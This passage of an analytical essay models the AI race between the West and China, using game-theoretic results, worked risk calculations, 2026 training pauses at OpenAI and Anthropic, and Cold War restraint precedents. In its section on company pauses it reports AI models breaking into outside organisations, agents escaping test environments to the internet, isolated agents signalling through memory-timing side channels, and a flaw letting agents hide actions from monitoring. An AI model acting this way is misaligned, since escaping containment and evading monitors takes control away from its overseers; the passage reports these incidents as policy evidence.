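When the teams know one another's capabilities, a second team that trails by Δ can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be less than *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or lower, which means at least a 70% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the same lead would allow a safety level of up to 0.6.

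This is the simplest form of the argument that the West needs a large lead to be careful. But in this formula, halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
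| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams usually increase the danger, partly because they make a close competitor more likely. Information about rivals usually increases it too, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. This seems to count against Amodei's embedded evaluators and against incident reporting, since both would tell rivals more about each other.

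However, the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and reach the opposite conclusion about transparency. A firm that can hide its newest models for a while can build a lead before its competitor reacts, which makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could help by shortening this delay. Real AI companies can change course from month to month, so their model is probably the better guide on transparency.

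### When a leader would pause alone

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams at full enmity fear a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be far worse than losing, even if the winner takes everything. Sinha applied this second model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to Amodei's plan. In it, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. Pausing removes a country's own risk but makes it less likely to win.

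Let *C* be the cost of losing control, measured against a gain of 1 from winning safely. If the winner takes everything and the countries are fairly sure of what superintelligence requires (an uncertainty setting of 0.1), the formulas give these outcomes:

| Stable outcome | Equal rivals | Leader with a 90% chance of winning an equal contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.0 |
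| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | *C* from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.7 |

A clear leader therefore has reason to pause alone once losing control would be about as bad for it as winning would be good. The follower joins only if it thinks losing control would be nearly four times that bad. Between those two points, the leader pauses while the follower continues, which is the situation Amodei fears. Even then, pausing is better than racing by the leader's own values.

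A country that "pauses" here can still win. In the second column, the leader's chance of finishing first falls from 90% to 67% when it pauses and the follower races. This kind of pause is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a complete halt in development, so these results do not show that a leader should accept one.

The number of competitors can also matter more than either model suggests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that when few firms compete, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. American companies might therefore race each other even if China were far behind.

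### A worked example

Suppose that the side that arrives first causes a catastrophe with probability 0.20 if it is a racing West, 0.10 if it is a careful West, and 0.30 if it is the rival. The rival arrives first with probability 0.1 if the West races, and with a higher probability, *L*, if the West slows.

If the West races, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21.

If the West slows, it is (1 − *L*) × 0.10 + *L* × 0.30 = 0.10 + 0.20*L*.

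Slowing lowers the total as long as 0.10 + 0.20*L* is below 0.21, which means *L* below 0.55. The same calculation for other rivals gives:

| Rival's own risk | Total if the West races | Total if the West slows | Slowing lowers the total if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.10*L* | *L* is below 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 + 0.20*L* | *L* is below 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 + 0.40*L* | *L* is below about 0.33 |

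If the rival is no more dangerous than a racing West, slowing never raises the total risk, even if it makes the rival certain to arrive first. If the rival's risk is 0.50, slowing lowers the total risk only while the West's chance of losing the race, *L*, is below one in three. Even if the rival were certain to cause a catastrophe, slowing would still lower the total risk if *L* were below 0.20.

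The answer also depends on how much safer the West becomes by slowing down. If care lowered the West's risk only from 0.20 to 0.18, the limit against a rival with a risk of 0.30 would fall from 0.55 to 0.25. A slowdown is therefore much harder to justify if researchers do not use the time well.

### Who holds power, and how the rival reacts

Only catastrophes count as harm in the example, so a safe Chinese victory is no worse than a safe American one. Suppose instead that a safe victory by the rival is half as bad as a catastrophe. Against the rival with a risk of 0.30, the expected harm is 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245 from racing and 0.10 + 0.55*L* from slowing. Slowing is then better only if *L* is below about 0.26, down from 0.55.

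The example also holds the rival's risk fixed. If the rival felt less hurried and its risk fell from 0.30 to 0.20 when the West slowed, slowing would always lower the total. If the rival instead cut corners to seize its chance and its risk rose to 0.50, slowing would help only while *L* was below about 0.28.

Fudenberg and Koh show why either reaction is possible. They model two AI firms that care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, a leader does better by slowing for a while, even against a firm that always races. In between, it is stable for both to race or for both to slow, so the result depends on what each expects of the other. In one such case, a leader that slows until its rival catches up ends up permanently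 safe if the rival then slows too. If the rival never slows, the leader does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced all along. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe one another well, each may keep going in the hope that the other will stop first.

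One experiment with human players gives mixed evidence about how a rival would react to restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players advanced one step in a round by choosing safe development and 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, while those who fell behind remained tempted to take risks. This suggests that Western restraint would make China less likely to take risks in response, but that China would still be tempted to take them while it was behind. Players in a game have much less at stake than governments, however.

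### Followers who slow because the leader slows

If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, *L* would rise more slowly than a simple comparison of speeds suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) calculates how much more slowly. In its simplest model, the follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount each month, while copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Copying therefore contributes less as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped.

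Let *u* be the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, catching up takes (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times as long as the original lead. For a lead of seven or eight months, that gives:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Months before it catches a leader that has halted |
|---|---|
| None | 7 to 8 |
| 50% | About 10 to 11 |
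| 80% | About 14 to 16 |

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, and worked backwards to get the 81%, so the example is not independent evidence that copying matters so much. If Beren is right that distillation contributes little to Chinese progress, the first row of the table may be closer to the truth, unless Chinese developers learn as much from American ideas in other ways.

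According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He reasons that a slower United States would also slow China. One of his proposals would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

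A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. To avoid being overtaken, it only has to advance as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's example, the leader could cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to about 1% and still stay ahead.

But being first gives little protection if a reckless follower is close behind. At roughly that share, Gan's model gives a 72% chance of catastrophe, because the follower's systems have become dangerous too. The chance falls to 41% with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety research, and rises to 80% if both countries race. All these percentages depend on the assumption that the leader alone, at full speed, would have a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, so the comparisons between them are more useful than the levels.

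Some American rules could raise the total risk. Gan tests a rule, similar to Amodei's proposed waiting period, that makes developers do their research with a model from several months earlier. It lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68% but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 87%. Most of the delay comes when AI is already very capable, which lets the unrestrained follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Spreading the delay more evenly avoids much of the problem. This is a reason to start slowing before the most dangerous models exist, but Amodei argues that earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much.

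Most of these figures are also based on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country finishes, for example because it then stops the other's project. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first to finish can stop the other, but 79% if the second carries on. A careful country that finishes first would therefore still have to keep the other's project from causing a catastrophe.

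### What Western companies have done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus made its caution depend on its lead, which is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula predicts.

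That spring, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws. But the company continued development, and by June it had a successor, Mythos 5.

OpenAI and Anthropic did interrupt some of their training between July and September 2026:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To improve isolation and monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face |
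| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | To improve security after its models broke into outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error |

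OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The Russian magazine also reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. This added requirement is lasting but fairly small. Under the Institute for Progress's rule that each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months of lead, needing 20% more computing power for the same result shortens a lead by less than a month.

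During the September pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by telling teams of agents to try to escape from their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In one test, supposedly isolated agents passed information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, with no live internet access (The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

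The repairs may not be complete. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

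OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days, about a tenth of a seven- or eight-month lead. They probably shortened the American lead by less than that, since some research continued and other companies could keep working.

Amodei's "extra year or two" is far longer, between one and a half and three and a half times the whole lead. The pauses also had a narrower purpose, which was to repair security after the companies' own systems had misbehaved, and OpenAI restarted once it thought it had made the repairs. This is good evidence that the companies will accept short interruptions after an obvious failure, but weak evidence that they would stop for a year over a danger that researchers only predict.

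### Did China respond?

There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer slowed its training because an American company had paused. Z.ai announced its two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights around when OpenAI announced its August pause, but it cited the model's hacking ability. In October, other Chinese companies weakened their models' hacking abilities after the Chinese government proposed export controls.

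China may even have responded to Mythos by speeding up, since one of ChinaFile's contributors described a new urgency there to build comparable tools. Yet China did not visibly catch up while the Americans paused, and in late November the gap seemed, if anything, to be growing. New limits on chips could explain that, and pauses of a few weeks are too short to show up in estimates of the gap that differ by several months. The events of 2026 therefore don't show whether China would follow a serious American slowdown.

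### Three earlier cases

Governments have restrained themselves without a binding agreement before, and their rivals reacted in very different ways.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain finished their own tests that autumn and then stopped while the three governments negotiated. After a few final Soviet tests in early November, none of them tested for nearly three years. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 after preparing in secret, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

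The moratorium shows that rivals can match each other's restraint for years without a treaty, but that the side that prepares to resume gains an advantage. A Western government that paused AI development would lose more time than the pause itself if its researchers left and its data centres moved to other work. It could reduce this loss by keeping its teams together to work on safety research.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then greatly expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

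The Soviet biological weapons programme gives the strongest historical support to the claim that a rival will carry on regardless. It began before Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969 and continued afterwards, so American restraint neither created it nor ended it. The United States still lost little, because its nuclear weapons deterred an attack. A country that gave up frontier AI might have no comparable substitute.

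In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Both sides removed thousands of weapons from service, although neither inspected the other's cuts and Washington later doubted that Russia had completed its share.

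These weapons had lost much of their military value with the end of the Cold War, and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of its warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. Washington and Beijing could come to share a similar fear about AI. But neither thinks frontier AI is losing its value, so a quick response like Gorbachev's is much less likely.

### What each kind of restraint costs in lead

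If the West acted alone with a lead of seven or eight months, the likely costs would be roughly:

| Kind of restraint | Cost in lead |
|---|---|
| Delaying or limiting release | None in capability, and followers have less to copy |
| Delaying one company's largest training run by a few weeks | Days |
| Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research | Up to about two months |
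| Halting all frontier development for one year | The whole lead, unless copying provides at least 60 to 70% of Chinese progress |
| Halting it for two years | The whole lead, unless copying provides well over 90% |
| Refusing to build superintelligence | Nothing until a rival is able to build it, then possibly everything |

The estimates for the delayed training run and the waiting period come from Lifland and his group. Those for the halts come from Gan's formula, which assumes that the follower's research speed is constant. If Chinese research sped up during a halt, through more chips or better AI assistants, China would catch up sooner. In a one-year halt, the West would be relying on a disputed estimate of how much China copies. Few people would claim that copying provides over 90% of Chinese progress, so a two-year halt would need tighter chip controls or an agreement with China.

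A reciprocal halt preserves the leader's lead as long as both sides comply, but the longer it lasts, the less time each side has to react if the other cheats. In Gan's main example, computing power keeps doubling every six months while development is stopped. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries had not changed. Inspectors would have to find violations faster with each year of the halt, or the agreement would have to slow the growth in chips as well.
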